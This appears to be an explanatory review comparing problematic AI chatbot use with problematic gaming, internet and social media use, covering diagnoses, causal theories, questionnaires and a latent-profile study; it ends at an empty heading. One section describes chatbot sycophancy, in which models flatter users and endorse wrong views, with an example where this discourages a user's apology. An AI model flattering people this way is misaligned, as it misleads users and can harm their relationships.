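# Excessive AI use compared with problematic internet, social media and gaming use: grades, loneliness and social withdrawal

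## How heavy internet, gaming, social media and AI use came to be studied as problems

Problematic use of a technology is use that a person struggles to control and that harms daily life. Researchers have written about it for more than forty years, first for video games, then for long hours on the internet, later for social media, and recently for AI chatbots such as ChatGPT. They have linked problematic use of the older technologies to lower grades, loneliness (feeling a lack of wanted connection, whether or not one is alone) and social withdrawal (a measurable drop in contact with other people). Similar claims are now made about heavy AI use, but researchers have not settled how closely it follows the same pattern or whether the causes are the same.

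If problematic AI use works like problematic gaming, students, parents and clinicians can borrow treatments already tried for gaming. Cognitive behavioural therapy has the strongest evidence among these, according to Nagata, Helmer and colleagues (2026) in *Overview of systematic reviews and meta-analyses on problematic video game use*. If it works differently, a limit on hours may not prevent the harm, because a student can have a chatbot write a whole essay in five minutes. Vasiliu (2026), in *Problematic use of generative artificial intelligence chatbots*, points out that current diagnostic methods often fail to separate problematic internet use that is a disorder in its own right from use that merely accompanies anxiety, depression or trauma. The same doubt applies to a patient who talks to a chatbot half the night. The comparison also matters to regulators. In November 2026, experts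 called for stricter rules on digital platforms, as reported in Euronews' *‘Problematic internet use’ is a growing health concern, experts warn* (2026).

### From gambling to the internet

Concern about heavy video gaming predates the public internet. In 1983, Soper and Miller wrote in a school counselling journal about "junk-time junkies", students who seemed addicted to video games. In the 1990s, researchers measured video game addiction with criteria for pathological gambling from the Diagnostic and Statistical Manual of Mental Disorders (DSM), the American Psychiatric Association's handbook of diagnoses.

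Kimberly Young, a psychologist at the University of Pittsburgh at Bradford, did the same for the internet in *Internet Addiction*, a paper presented in Toronto on 15 August 1996. She rewrote the gambling criteria as eight yes-or-no questions. A later chapter for clinicians with the same main title, *Internet Addiction* (Young, 1999), lists them in full. Does the person think constantly about being online, need more and more time there, repeatedly try and fail to cut back, or become restless or low when cutting back? Does the person stay online longer than intended, put a relationship, job or education at risk, lie about the extent of use, or go online to escape problems or a bad mood? Anyone who answered yes to five or more counted as addicted, unless a manic episode explained the behaviour better. The cut-off of five also came from gambling, and Young wrote that the scale needed further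 study.

Young's first findings resembled today's claims about AI. Among the students she surveyed, 58 percent reported worse study habits, a significant drop in grades, missed classes or academic probation because of excessive internet use. Of those she classed as addicts, 53 percent reported serious relationship problems. These figures are weak evidence of harm. The 58 percent combines four outcomes and relies on the students' own view of what caused their trouble. In the later journal version of *Internet Addiction*, Young compared 396 "dependent" users with only 100 others, so her sample was not a cross-section of internet users. She also cited a university provost's finding that 43 percent of a group of dismissed students had failed because of late-night sessions on the campus network, but she gave no figure for late-night sessions among students who passed.

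### The two gaming diagnoses

Gaming got further towards official recognition than the internet as a whole. In 2013 the American Psychiatric Association put "internet gaming disorder" into the fifth edition of its manual, DSM-5, in a section for conditions that need further study. It remains a research proposal there. In plain words, the nine criteria are:

1. The player is preoccupied with games.
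2. The player has withdrawal symptoms, such as moodiness or anxiety, when unable to play.
3. The player needs to spend more and more time on games (tolerance).
4. The player has tried to control the gaming and failed.
5. The player has lost interest in earlier hobbies and entertainment.
6. The player carries on despite knowing that gaming is causing psychological or social problems.
7. The player has deceived relatives, therapists or others about the amount of gaming.
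8. The player uses games to escape or relieve a bad mood.
9. The player has endangered or lost an important relationship, job, or educational or career opportunity through gaming.

A diagnosis would require at least five of the nine within twelve months, together with significant distress or impairment.

The World Health Organization (WHO) went further by making gaming disorder a full diagnosis in the eleventh revision of the International Classification of Diseases, ICD-11. Its member states approved the revision on 25 May 2019, according to WHO's *Clinical descriptions and diagnostic requirements for ICD-11 mental, behavioural and neurodevelopmental disorders* (2024), and it took effect in 2022. The diagnosis requires three features: impaired control over gaming, a growing priority for gaming over other interests and daily activities, and continued or increased gaming despite negative consequences.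 WHO's *Frequently Asked Questions* add that the pattern must significantly impair the person's family, social, school, working or other life, and would normally have lasted at least twelve months. The full definition, reproduced in CISMeF's *Gaming disorder*, an entry in a French hospital's medical catalogue, lets a clinician accept marked distress in place of impairment and shorten the twelve months when the symptoms are severe.

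The two sets of rules can pick out different people. ICD-11 requires impaired control in every case, whereas DSM-5 asks for any five of nine symptoms, so a player could meet the DSM-5 threshold without ever having tried to cut down. Two players could also both qualify under DSM-5 with only one symptom in common. Some of the nine symptoms do a poor job of distinguishing players with the disorder from those without it. Nagata and colleagues note, for example, that both groups report playing to escape negative feelings. Both manuals look for distress or functional impairment, which means real damage to study, work, health or relationships. Neither sets a number of hours, and frequent play alone is not enough for a diagnosis.

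### Social media and AI: no diagnosis

*Loneliness and Problematic Social Media Use Among Adolescents* (2026) notes that neither manual contains a diagnosis of social media addiction or internet addiction. Some researchers think that severe cases could fall under a residual ICD-11 category, "other specified disorders due to addictive behaviours", a possibility mentioned in *Problematic gaming, problematic social media use, and psychological well-being in adolescents* (2026). Because there are no agreed criteria, estimates of how many people have a problem with social media vary widely, from 3.5 to 25 percent in *Validation of the DSM-5 internet gaming disorder framework for clinical diagnosis* (2026).

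Researchers have largely stopped treating the internet itself as the problem. Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Co-developmental trajectories of specific problematic usage of the internet*, write that adolescents develop problems with games, social media or short videos, each with its own rewards, and that the internet is the means of delivering them. *The Problematic Behaviour Scale (PBS-5)* (2026) lists eight main forms of problematic internet use that a European research network has proposed. They include gaming, gambling, shopping, social media use and digital hoarding, but not chatbot use.

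Research on AI use is where research on social media use was some years ago, with questionnaires and prevalence figures but no diagnosis. Vasiliu found at least seven questionnaires for problematic chatbot use, all in an early stage of testing, and confirms that neither ICD-11 nor the current DSM recognises any disorder of AI use. Vasiliu also cites a figure of more than 987 million chatbot users worldwide, who use them to write essays and code, plan travel and get health advice. *Generative Artificial Intelligence Use and Adolescent Mental Health* (Nagata, Hur and colleagues, 2026) reports that about a third of those aged 4 to 17 use generative AI daily, and that nearly one in five adolescents have used it for emotional support or mental health guidance. It also reports that 59 percent of teenagers say students at their school regularly cheat with it, though this measures teenagers' beliefs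 about their classmates rather than actual cheating.

Most of this use involves general-purpose assistants, such as ChatGPT, which people use for many tasks. People use companion chatbots, such as Replika or Character.AI, mainly for company. But some people also confide in ChatGPT, so the product someone uses is only a rough guide to what they use it for.

### Three meanings of "AI dependency"

Studies of "AI dependency" define it in different ways. Some define it as compulsive use, the definition closest to gaming disorder, in which the person keeps returning to the chatbot, tries to stop and cannot, and neglects other things. *A critical narrative synthesis of psychological correlates, measurement, and reported findings* (2026) reserves the word dependence for cases with impaired control or functional harm. It does not count frequent use as dependence, even when that use matters a great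 deal to the person.

Others mean cognitive over-reliance, in which people leave so much thinking to AI that their own skills decline or fail to develop. *Are students dependent on AI in writing courses?* (2026) defines dependence as voluntarily giving up one's own thinking, for instance by leaving critical judgement and decisions to the machine. Routine help with wording, summaries or code does not count. According to *Artificial intelligence dependency in college students* (2026), reliance becomes a concern when it is rigid or hard to restrain, or when students start fewer tasks on their own and check the output less. None of the nine gaming criteria covers loss of skill, and a student could have this problem badly without craving, lying or much screen time.

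Emotional dependence is a separate problem, in which a person needs a chatbot for comfort or company and feels distress without it. *Addicted, attached, or just delegating?*, a 2026 review of the research on problematic AI use, places six quite different studies under psychological and emotional dependence. One used a theory of love, made up of intimacy, passion and commitment, to study how people relate to ChatGPT. Another linked dependence to low self-esteem and social anxiety, and a third examined whether being ignored by parents and friends who are on their phones makes young people more likely to turn to AI.

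The terminology makes these conditions easy to confuse. Vasiliu defines dependence as a psychological reliance that need not involve loss of control or clear impairment, yet ranks it as more severe than problematic use, which he defines as involving impairment or distress. A student classed as "dependent" in one study may therefore be classed as only a frequent user in another. "Problematic AI use" is the safer general term because it refers to harm without implying a diagnosis. "AI dependency" and "AI addiction" are best kept for discussing studies where those terms appear, partly because researchers still dispute whether heavy AI use is an addiction.

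### Three statistics

Studies of all these media report their results mostly as three kinds of number. One is a difference divided by the standard deviation, which lets researchers compare results from different scales. The standard deviation measures how widely scores spread around their average. On an exam with an average of 70 and a standard deviation of 10, about two thirds of students score between 60 and 80 if the scores follow a bell curve. Suppose that students who had practised with a chatbot averaged 67 on this exam and students who had practised without one averaged 70. The gap is 3/10, or 0.3 standard deviations, and the average chatbot user would score higher than about 38% of the other group.

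The correlation r measures how closely two things go together across people. To calculate it, researchers express each person's two scores as distances from the average in standard deviations (z), multiply the two, and average the products over everyone:

r = average of (z₁ × z₂)

The result lies between −1 and +1, and 0 means no straight-line relation. If gaming scores and exam marks correlate at r = −0.2, the best straight-line guess for a student one standard deviation above average in gaming is a mark 0.2 standard deviations below average, or two points on the exam above. The square of r is the share of the variation in marks that goes along with gaming, here 0.04, or 4 percent. The correlation does not show which of the two came first.

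By the usual convention, a result is statistically significant if chance would produce one at least as large less than 5 percent of the time when no real relation exists. Whether a result meets this threshold depends heavily on the number of people studied. Chance would produce a correlation of at least 0.10 about 32 percent of the time among 100 students but only about 0.2 percent of the time among 1,000, so the same weak correlation is significant only in the larger group. Many surveys in this field have thousands of participants, so the size of a correlation deserves more attention than whether it is significant.

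### Four tests of a parallel

Four comparisons can show how far problematic AI use resembles the older problems. Each should be made separately for grades, loneliness and social withdrawal, because AI use could affect loneliness as social media use does, yet affect learning in a way that social media use never did.

The easiest comparison is whether heavy AI users report the same symptoms as gamers, such as failed attempts to stop, withdrawal and neglected activities. A match can be partly an artefact of the questionnaires. Li and colleagues, for example, measured problematic use of short videos with a scale made by replacing "the internet" with "short videos" in Young's internet questions. Any technology that researchers study this way will appear to have much the same symptoms, because the questions cover no others.

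If AI use is the same kind of problem as gaming or social media use, it should correlate with grades, loneliness and social withdrawal in the same direction and about as strongly. But similar correlations can have different causes. Chatbot use and loneliness would be positively correlated if chatbots crowded out friends, if people without friends sought out chatbots, or if depression led to both.

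Researchers question the same people at intervals to help tell whether heavy use leads to loneliness or the reverse. They check whether heavy use predicts later loneliness among people who were equally lonely at the start, and then whether loneliness predicts later heavy use. If AI use really parallels use of the older media, the order should be the same for both. Even so, an unmeasured event, such as a change of school or a parents' divorce, can precede both heavy use and loneliness and make one look like the cause of the other.

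In experiments, researchers decide at random who uses the technology. They can pay randomly chosen people to give up social media for a few weeks, or give a chatbot to one randomly chosen class and not to another. The groups then differ at the start only by chance, so a later gap in grades or loneliness that is too large to be chance must come from what the researchers changed. If AI and older media had the same effects in such experiments, that would be the best evidence of a common cause. But researchers can't make people lose control of their use, so an experiment with ordinary users may miss harm that affects only the few who cannot stop.

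## Why heavy use might harm grades or social life: the explanations and what each predicts for AI

A student who games every night and then fails an exam may have lost control of the gaming, may be using it to escape a miserable year at school, or may have had no time left to revise. Researchers had a theory for each possibility long before chatbots were common. The theories suggest different remedies and make different predictions about when heavy AI use should do any harm.

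### Addiction as six symptoms

Griffiths (2005) argued in *A "Components" Model of Addiction within a Biopsychosocial Framework* that every addiction, whether or not it involves a drug, has the same six components. He is a psychologist, and many of his examples came from the slot machine players he had studied.

Four of them resemble the DSM-5 criteria for gaming: salience (preoccupation), mood modification (a buzz as well as an escape), tolerance, and withdrawal, which can include headaches and insomnia. The fifth, conflict, covers damage to relationships, work, education or other interests, as well as inner conflict over wanting to cut down but being unable to. The sixth, relapse, is a quick return to the old pattern, even after years of control.

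Grades and friendships suffer when the activity conflicts with them and the person keeps choosing quick pleasure or relief over things whose benefits come later, such as revision or an evening with friends. The damage makes life more unpleasant, which makes the activity more tempting as a way to cope.

Griffiths requires all six components. Someone who stops without any withdrawal symptoms, or whose long hours conflict with nothing else in life, has what he calls a healthy enthusiasm. Requiring all six avoids labelling every keen gamer an addict, but it also weakens the model as an explanation of harm, because damage to relationships or education is one of the required symptoms. People who meet the definition will therefore have more of that damage, whatever caused it. Young and Brand (2017), in *Merging Theoretical Models and Therapy Approaches*, object that the model summarises symptoms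 and leaves out the psychological processes behind them.

The claim that the six belong together could prove wrong. If many chatbot users had failing grades and could not cut down, yet showed no tolerance or withdrawal, the model would not cover their problem. Tolerance is especially hard to judge with AI. For gambling, Griffiths had a physical measurement. Heart rates rose by about 22 beats a minute during play in both regular and occasional slot machine players, but only the regulars' rates began to drop as soon as they stopped playing. He inferred that regulars must play faster or more often to keep the high. A student who uses ChatGPT more each term may need more of it to get the same relief, or may just have more essays to write.

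### How an urge becomes a habit

The I-PACE (Interaction of Person-Affect-Cognition-Execution) model is an attempt to describe the missing process. *Integrating psychological and neurobiological considerations* introduced it in 2016 as an account of addictive online gaming, gambling, shopping, pornography use and communication. In 2019 Brand, Wegmann and colleagues, in *The Interaction of Person-Affect-Cognition-Execution (I-PACE) model for addictive behaviors*, extended it to offline addictive behaviour and separated the early stages of addiction from the later ones.

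The process starts with a person who is vulnerable because of, for instance, depression, social anxiety, impulsiveness or a hard childhood. A trigger, such as a bad mood or the sight of a game, produces an urge to play. At this stage, whether the person gives in depends largely on their general self-control. Playing brings pleasure or relief, and the player learns to expect games to fix a bad mood, so the next trigger produces a stronger urge. After many rounds, the urge becomes a craving. Self-control then weakens specifically around reminders of the game, and playing feels automatic even as schoolwork and friendships suffer.

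In *Current interpretations of the I-PACE model of behavioral addictions*, Brand, Müller and colleagues (2025) later qualified two parts of this account. As an addiction develops, relief becomes more important, usually in waves, but it does not replace pleasure. Behaviour that feels automatic probably still has a goal, such as avoiding a bad mood.

They also report a German comparison of 284 people with addictive use, 305 with risky use and 424 with unproblematic use of games, shopping sites, pornography or social networks. The addictive group did worst on every test of decision-making, mental flexibility and self-control, and adjusting for depression and anxiety did not change the result. This fits the I-PACE model, but a comparison between groups can't show whether poor self-control came before the heavy use or after it. The differences were most robust for shopping and pornography, which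 are less like chatbots than social networks are. If new users became heavy users with failing grades while their cravings and self-control stayed the same, that would be evidence against the model.

*Are students dependent on AI in writing courses?* has already applied the model to AI, in a survey at two Chinese universities. Academic stress, trust in AI and knowledge of AI all helped to predict dependence. But the study used over-reliance as the model's "execution" component, where Brand and colleagues put self-control. The survey therefore shows which students rely on AI, without testing whether they have lost the ability to resist it.

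That gap matters because the model, as Young and Brand describe it, counts internet use as healthy rather than addictive if it meets a need and then stops. A student who closes ChatGPT as soon as an essay is finished would therefore count as a healthy user, even if ChatGPT wrote the essay.

### Heavy use as a way of coping

Daniel Kardefelt-Winther thought researchers had been too quick to assume addiction. In *A conceptual and methodological critique of internet addiction research* (2013), he proposed a theory of compensatory internet use, in which people go online to escape real problems or relieve bad moods, and sometimes suffer for it. The problem in the person's life comes first. It creates a need that motivates them to go online, and their use stays heavy for as long as the need lasts.

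Kardefelt Winther's 2014 thesis, *Excessive internet use*, attributes the harm to what people neglect while they are online. It argues that they carry on because the relief matters more to them than the harm. Cutting back may be the wrong advice, because a lonely student who gives up a game is still lonely and has lost a source of comfort.

Kardefelt-Winther (2014), in *Problematizing excessive online gaming and its psychological predictors*, tested part of the theory on 702 players of World of Warcraft, an online fantasy game. He asked whether playing had made them lose sleep, meals or friends, hurt their performance at school or work, or caused conflict at home. Lonelier players reported more such harm (r = 0.24), as did more stressed players (r = 0.30). When he added the players' motives to the analysis, the share of the variation in harm that it explained rose from 14 to 32 percent. The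 wish to escape and the wish to advance in the game were the strong predictors. Loneliness, social anxiety and stress were no longer significant, and he concluded that motives explain how such troubles lead to harm.

Kardefelt-Winther's results support his explanation better for stress than for loneliness. When he added players' motives to the analysis, the coefficient for stress, which measures its own contribution to harm, fell from 0.254 to 0.107. The coefficient for loneliness barely changed, from 0.092 to 0.085. Both would still have been significant at the usual 5 percent level, but he used a stricter threshold. Lonely players were more likely to play to escape (r = 0.33), but not more likely to play for company (r = −0.01). Kardefelt-Winther suggests that company in a game may not make up for missing company elsewhere. A chatbot that replies only to its user might make up for it better,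 or at least feel as if it did.

In the thesis, playing to escape was also associated with more problems among gamers and online poker players who were stressed or had low self-esteem than among other players. If the same holds for AI, and two students spend equal hours confiding in a chatbot, the one who is stressed or has low self-esteem would be likely to have more problems.

Yao, Qi and colleagues (2025) tested the theory on 563 chatbot users in *Connecting self-esteem to problematic AI chatbot use*. Those with lower self-esteem reported more problematic use, and social anxiety, escapism and "flow" (complete absorption in something enjoyable) accounted for part of the link. The researchers measured everything at the same time, so problematic use may equally have lowered self-esteem. The theory would be wrong if loneliness or stress did not come before heavy use, or if contented users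 were harmed as much as troubled ones.

### Lost hours and lost requests

Displacement is the simplest explanation, because it needs neither loss of control nor an earlier problem. A day has 24 hours, so the time that a new activity takes must come from others:

hours of use = hours lost from study + sleep + company + everything else

Two hours of gaming don't reduce study time if they replace two hours of television. If they replace homework, the student gets less practice, and if they replace sleep, the student is tired in class. If they replace time with friends, the student has fewer shared experiences and perhaps, later, fewer invitations. HomeNet, a study of American households new to the internet in the 1990s, made this worry about losing time with other people widely known.

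It is harder to work out how much social time an activity displaces when the activity is itself social. Kardefelt Winther recalls spending about five hours on a normal weekday on games or the internet when he was growing up, as a way to be with friends when schedules and distance kept them apart. Such an hour counts as time with friends as well as time spent gaming. Displacement would be the wrong explanation if heavy users studied, slept and saw friends as much as everyone else and still had lower grades or felt lonelier.

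AI complicates the calculation further because it can save time, and because it can replace a request for help in very few minutes. A student who asks a chatbot about a maths problem, or about a row with a parent, may not ask a classmate or a friend. The question takes one minute, but talking to the friend might have taken an hour. A study that counts only hours of use would miss this displacement. In their review of generative AI and adolescents, Nagata and colleagues describe a similar concern, that relying heavily on AI for support could leave young people with less real contact and fewer chances to learn to cope.

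### When the chatbot does the schoolwork

Cognitive offloading means using something outside one's head to do mental work, such as writing down a phone number instead of memorising it. A game or social media feed can distract a student from writing an essay, whereas a chatbot can write the essay for them, so AI use may harm learning without reducing study time.

*Are students dependent on AI in writing courses?* describes a "dependence paradox". A student who finds writing hard gives part of it to AI, which brings relief and often a decent result. But the student gets less practice, so the next essay feels harder and they give more of it to AI. Students with little confidence in their ability may be especially likely to start this cycle, since AI offers a way to avoid failing. Using a chatbot for grammar can free attention for the argument, but using it for the argument removes the practice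 the essay was meant to give.

Unlike any of the older theories, this explanation predicts that marks for work done at home could hold steady or rise while marks in exams without AI fall. The explanation would be wrong if students who had handed over their core thinking to AI later did just as well without it as similar students who had not. Experiments on lost learning test this directly.

Some heavy users do describe such a problem. For *Development and validation of the conversational AI dependence scale*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2025) interviewed 31 Chinese students who rated themselves highly dependent on AI. Alongside Griffiths's components, they found "cognitive outsourcing", which included mental laziness, and "virtual intimacy". Neither became a separate category in the final questionnaire, which covers loss of control, withdrawal, changes in mood and negative effects. This is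 only weak evidence that outsourcing is part of ordinary addiction, because Chen and colleagues began with just four questions about it, and they removed any question that fitted several categories and any category left with fewer than three questions.

### An agreeable partner

People can also use a chatbot as a friend. It is available at any hour, replies at once and adapts to the user. It also tends to flatter users and endorse what they say, even when they are wrong, which is called sycophancy. Sycophancy arises partly from a common training method, reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people compare a model's answers and developers train the model to produce more of the kind those people prefer. People often prefer answers that take their side, so the training can reward agreement as well as accuracy.

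Sycophancy could harm friendships without using up much time. Suppose a student quarrels with a friend and tells a chatbot only one side of the story. The chatbot agrees that the friend behaved badly, so the student feels vindicated and doesn't apologise. The friendship cools, and the student now finds the chatbot easier company. Nagata and colleagues cite research in which a single exchange with a sycophantic AI made people surer of themselves and less willing to accept responsibility in a conflict. This supports the idea that the chatbot's agreement could discourage an apology, but it doesn't show that friendships end as a result. The explanation would be much weaker if people who used a more critical chatbot drifted from their friends just as often.

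Games and social feeds keep people using them in other ways. Griffiths (2005), in *The biopsychosocial approach to addiction*, lists features that keep people at slot machines, including short gaps between bets, near misses and sounds that announce a win. Many video games similarly offer frequent points, levels and prizes. A social feed offers likes, which come from other people and at times the user cannot predict. It also invites social comparison, in which users measure their own lives against the flattering moments others choose to post. A private conversation with a chatbot has no audience and no one to compare oneself with. If social media makes users feel worse through comparison, chatbots should do less of that harm. They pose a nearly opposite risk, which is that they may give users approval they have not earned.

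No feature affects everyone in the same way. Griffiths argues that addiction depends on the person and the setting as well as the activity, and points out that most American soldiers who used drugs addictively in Vietnam stopped once they were home. Likewise, a student may find an agreeable chatbot hard to stop using during a lonely first term but have little trouble stopping a year later.

### Two hours a day: an example

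A hypothetical student, Maya, spends two hours a day on a game, a social media feed or a chatbot. With the chatbot, she spends one hour on homework that used to take two, and the other hour talking about her day.

If heavy use does harm by displacing study, sleep and time with friends, gaming and social media should do about equal harm when they take the same hours from each. A chatbot should do less harm to a student who saves an hour on homework by using it and then spends that hour talking to it, because she still sleeps and sees her friends as much as before. Her friendships are at risk only if she now tells the chatbot things she would otherwise have told her friends.

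Cognitive offloading predicts a worse outcome from the same chatbot use. Maya loses up to two hours a day of unaided practice, depending on which tasks she gives the chatbot. Her homework marks may improve, but the lost practice would lower her marks in exams she sits without it. Gaming and scrolling through her feed don't have this effect, though either may leave her less time to practise.

Under the addiction theories, whether two hours a day is harmful depends on how well the person can control their use. Suppose Maya decides to stop for the week before her exams. If she manages it easily, the components model and I-PACE give little reason to expect harm. If she becomes irritable, gives in on the second evening and cancels plans with friends to continue, both models predict harm, whichever of the three technologies she uses.

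According to the compensation explanation, the effects of Maya's use depend on what her life was like before the habit began. If she had just moved to a new school and knew nobody, her loneliness came first, and taking the technology away could leave her worse off. Her grades would suffer if she used it to avoid revision. If she was content and had friends, the same two hours should do little damage.

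Sycophancy matters only for the chatbot, and mainly if Maya tells it about her quarrels. Social comparison would be a danger mostly with the social media feed.

| Explanation | Grades with heavy AI use | Friendships and loneliness with heavy AI use | Finding that would count against it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Components model | Fall when use conflicts with study and the other five symptoms are present | Suffer under the same conditions | Harmed users who cannot cut down but show no tolerance or withdrawal |
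| I-PACE | Fall as cravings grow and self-control around AI weakens | Suffer late in the same process | Harm develops while cravings and self-control stay unchanged |
| Compensation | Fall mainly among students who use AI to escape stress or failure | Loneliness comes before heavy use; AI may bring some relief | Loneliness or stress does not come first, or contented users suffer as much |
| Displacement | Fall if AI takes time from study or sleep; may rise if it saves time | Suffer if AI takes time or requests for help away from people | Harm without any loss of study, sleep or contact |
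| Cognitive offloading | Homework marks hold or rise; unaided exam marks fall | No direct effect | Students who hand over core work do equally well unaided |
| Sycophancy | No direct prediction, though uncritical praise could hide weak work | Suffer as users become less willing to admit fault | Users of critical and flattering chatbots lose touch with friends equally often |

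## Questionnaires: how problem use is scored, how common it is and whether the symptoms match

Before researchers can test any of these explanations, they have to decide who has a problem, and they almost always do this with a questionnaire. A report that 10 percent of students are addicted to AI, or that AI addicts have the same symptoms as gamers, therefore depends on which questions the researchers asked and what score they counted as addiction.

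### From answers to a percentage

Most scales have at least one question for each symptom. The Social Media Disorder Scale, described in *Bidirectional associations of problematic social media use and problematic gaming*, is typical. It has nine yes-or-no questions about the past year, such as whether the person often felt bad when unable to use social media. Each yes scores one point, and five points or more count as problematic use. Other scales offer five answers to each question, worth 1 to 5 points, so a nine-question scale gives a total between 9 and 45.

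Suppose 1,000 students fill in a nine-question scale of the second kind. 750 score 17 or less, 130 score 18 to 21, 70 score 22 to 25, 30 score 26 to 30, and 20 score 31 or more. From these same answers, 25 percent of the students are counted as having a problem if the cut-off is 18, 12 percent if it is 22, 5 percent if it is 26 and 2 percent if it is 31.

Researchers can choose a cut-off by interviewing some of the people who answered the questionnaire and finding the score that best separates those a clinician would diagnose from the rest. They can do this for gaming but not yet for AI use, because clinicians have no agreed diagnosis for it.

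Even for gaming, teams score the same questions differently. Li, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Comparing the Associations of Internet Addiction and Internet Gaming Disorder*, used a nine-question gaming scale and counted anyone who scored 22 or more as having a problem. Sánchez-Fernández and Borda-Mas (2025), in *Generalised and specific problematic internet use among Spanish university students*, used the same scale but counted anyone who answered 4 or 5 out of 5 to at least four questions. A player who answers 3 to all nine questions scores 27 and has a problem only by the first rule, while a player who answers 4 to four questions and 1 to the other five scores 21 and has a problem only by the second.

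One team found gaming disorder in 4.8 percent of first-year students at a university in Chengdu, and another found problematic gaming in 1.4 percent of students in Seville. These two percentages can't establish that Chinese students have more trouble with games than Spanish students, though that may well be true.

### Borrowed questions

*Addicted, attached, or just delegating?*, a review by Dagnino, Fante and colleagues, shows what researchers have asked AI users. The team searched two databases in July 2025 and kept 37 of 1,664 records. Almost all the studies were one-time surveys. Seventeen came from China, four from Peru and three from the Philippines, and 20 sampled college or university students.

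Many teams measured problem AI use by rewording scales for social media addiction, smartphone addiction, computer addiction and compulsive use of mobile apps. One team took seven questions from a scale for fast food addiction. The Problematic ChatGPT Use Scale follows the DSM-5 criteria for gaming disorder.

Researchers were already adapting questionnaires in this way before chatbots. *Problematic gaming, problematic social media use, and psychological well-being in adolescents* reports that the nine questions of the Social Media Disorder Scale come from the gaming criteria. *Moral Disengagement and Unethical Generative AI Use as the Chain Mediators* uses a six-question scale about "conversational AI" and changes only that term, to "generative AI" (GAI). One of the statements is "I felt an urge to use GAI more and more".

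A scale adapted from gaming criteria can still produce evidence against a close parallel with gaming, for example if hardly any heavy AI users reported failed attempts to stop. But the gaming criteria leave out loss of skill, so a student who can no longer plan an essay without ChatGPT but feels no craving gets a low score, and everyone above the cut-off will have gaming-like symptoms. For this reason, Dagnino and colleagues conclude that most of these scales assume that problematic AI use shares a structure with gambling, gaming or social media problems instead of testing whether it does.

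Borrowed questions can also change meaning when they are applied to AI. *Association between perceived usefulness of generative AI for learning* includes the item "I get frustrated or irritable when I am unable to use generative AI" on its dependency scale. Agreeing with the same statement about a game would suggest withdrawal, but a student might agree with it about AI because a chatbot stopped working the night before a deadline, when a broken laptop would have been just as irritating.

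Dagnino and colleagues also compared how each study defined the problem with the questions it used. Seven studies defined the problem as cognitive over-reliance, but only two of them used questions about reliance. Three used addiction questions, and the other two used mixed or unclear measures. Of six studies that defined the problem as emotional dependence, four used addiction questions and one used questions about emotional attachment. A published finding about "emotional dependence" may therefore be about people who use AI too often and find it hard to stop.

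Some scales combine different problems into one score. One ChatGPT scale in the review includes "I find it difficult to stop using ChatGPT", "ChatGPT is like an intimate friend" and "I always prefer to use ChatGPT to find information". A satisfied user with no problem could agree with the last item. The eight questions in *Problematic generative AI use and mental health risks among Chinese university students* cover failed attempts to cut back, reduced independent thinking and emotional dependence, among other things, and produce a single total. A student who has stopped thinking independently could therefore get the same score as one who can't get through an evening without a chatbot.

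Researchers usually defend such totals by citing Cronbach's alpha, a statistic that approaches 1 when people answer all the questions in a similar way. The eight-question scale has a high alpha of 0.91. But alpha shows only that the answers are correlated, and it also rises when questions repeat each other. Isbulan, Ergene and Demirhan (2026), in *Is generative artificial intelligence becoming addictive?*, had to remove a question from the scale they were developing for undergraduates because it said nearly the same thing as "Life would feel unbearable without GAI tools in my daily routine".

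Isbulan and colleagues drew on internet, smartphone and gaming scales and added questions about relying on AI in place of one's own effort. Among 803 students, scores on these questions correlated moderately with scores for preoccupation, mood modification and functional impairment. Over-reliance thus seems to be related to these addiction symptoms but distinct from them. The scale doesn't measure tolerance, withdrawal or relapse separately, so it can't show whether over-reliance is correlated with them.

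Researchers have found some evidence of addiction symptoms among people they identified in another way. Dagnino and colleagues describe a study that measured emotional attachment to a chatbot and still found preoccupation, tolerance and withdrawal. This supports a parallel better than another high score on a gaming scale would, though it is only one study.

### The PUGenAIS-9 study

*Emotionally Vulnerable Subtype of Internet Gaming Disorder* (Sun, Wu and colleagues, 2025) is one of the most careful attempts to find out whether problematic AI use resembles gaming disorder. The researchers wrote 40 questions using the DSM-5 gaming criteria, earlier AI scales, 12 interviews and two focus groups. They sorted what participants said into nine categories based on the gaming criteria, so a complaint such as lost writing skill could not become a tenth symptom.

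The researchers first surveyed 1,508 adults in China and the United States between November 2024 and April 2025 and found that 31 of the questions fitted the nine categories well. They kept the strongest question from each category to form the PUGenAIS-9, which covers the past year and includes questions about trying and failing to use AI less, hiding the use from others, and neglecting hobbies or sports. A second sample of 1,426 adults answered this short version.

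Instead of setting a cut-off, Sun and colleagues used latent profile analysis, a statistical method that sorts people into groups with similar patterns of answers. Four groups fitted both samples best. In the second sample they looked like this:

| Profile | People | Share of sample | Average score | Share living in the US |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minimal risk | 491 | 34% | 12.4 | 78% |
| Low risk | 436 | 31% | 22.4 | 31% |
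| Moderate risk | 359 | 25% | 31.1 | 27% |
| High risk | 140 | 10% | 41.3 | 78% |

The high-risk group was about half as large in the first sample, so the study's estimate is 5 to 10 percent. That is the share of people who gave high answers to all nine questions, and no clinician examined them. The four groups had much the same pattern of symptoms at different levels of severity, which suggests that the method divided a continuous range into steps rather than finding a distinct kind of user.

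About 15 percent of the Americans fell into the high-risk group, compared with about 4 percent of the Chinese participants, but Americans also made up most of the minimal-risk group. Americans may be divided between those who hardly have a problem and those who have a severe one, or they may just be more inclined to choose the ends of an answer scale. Sun and colleagues checked whether people with the same underlying level of problems would give the same answers in both countries. For some questions they did not, and the team had to let four questions work differently in the two countries, so its conclusion that the scale performs consistently across them is too strong.

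For gaming, the difference is reversed. Sun and colleagues cite a prevalence of 12 percent in East Asia and about 3 percent worldwide. If problematic AI use were a form of gaming disorder, one might expect it to be more common among the Chinese participants, unless the answers are not comparable.

#### Does the symptom network match?

The team also drew a symptom network, a diagram in which each symptom is a point. The line between two points shows how closely those symptoms go together after the analysis accounts for the other seven. A symptom with many strong lines is central. Withdrawal, tolerance, failed attempts to cut back, distraction from work and serious problems at work or school were all central in both samples. Preoccupation and escape were peripheral.

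Sun and colleagues say that earlier studies of gaming found a similar structure, with conflict, withdrawal and tolerance at the centre. The findings do agree on this, but Sun and colleagues did not ask their own participants about gaming. They compared their network with networks in other papers, which studied different people at different times. Their nine questions were also written to match the gaming criteria, which made a similar network more likely.

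Of the symptoms, preoccupation and escape had the highest average scores, and serious problems at school or work had the lowest. Many AI users seem to share the milder symptoms of gaming disorder, but serious harm is much less common.

#### Does the "emotionally vulnerable" label fit?

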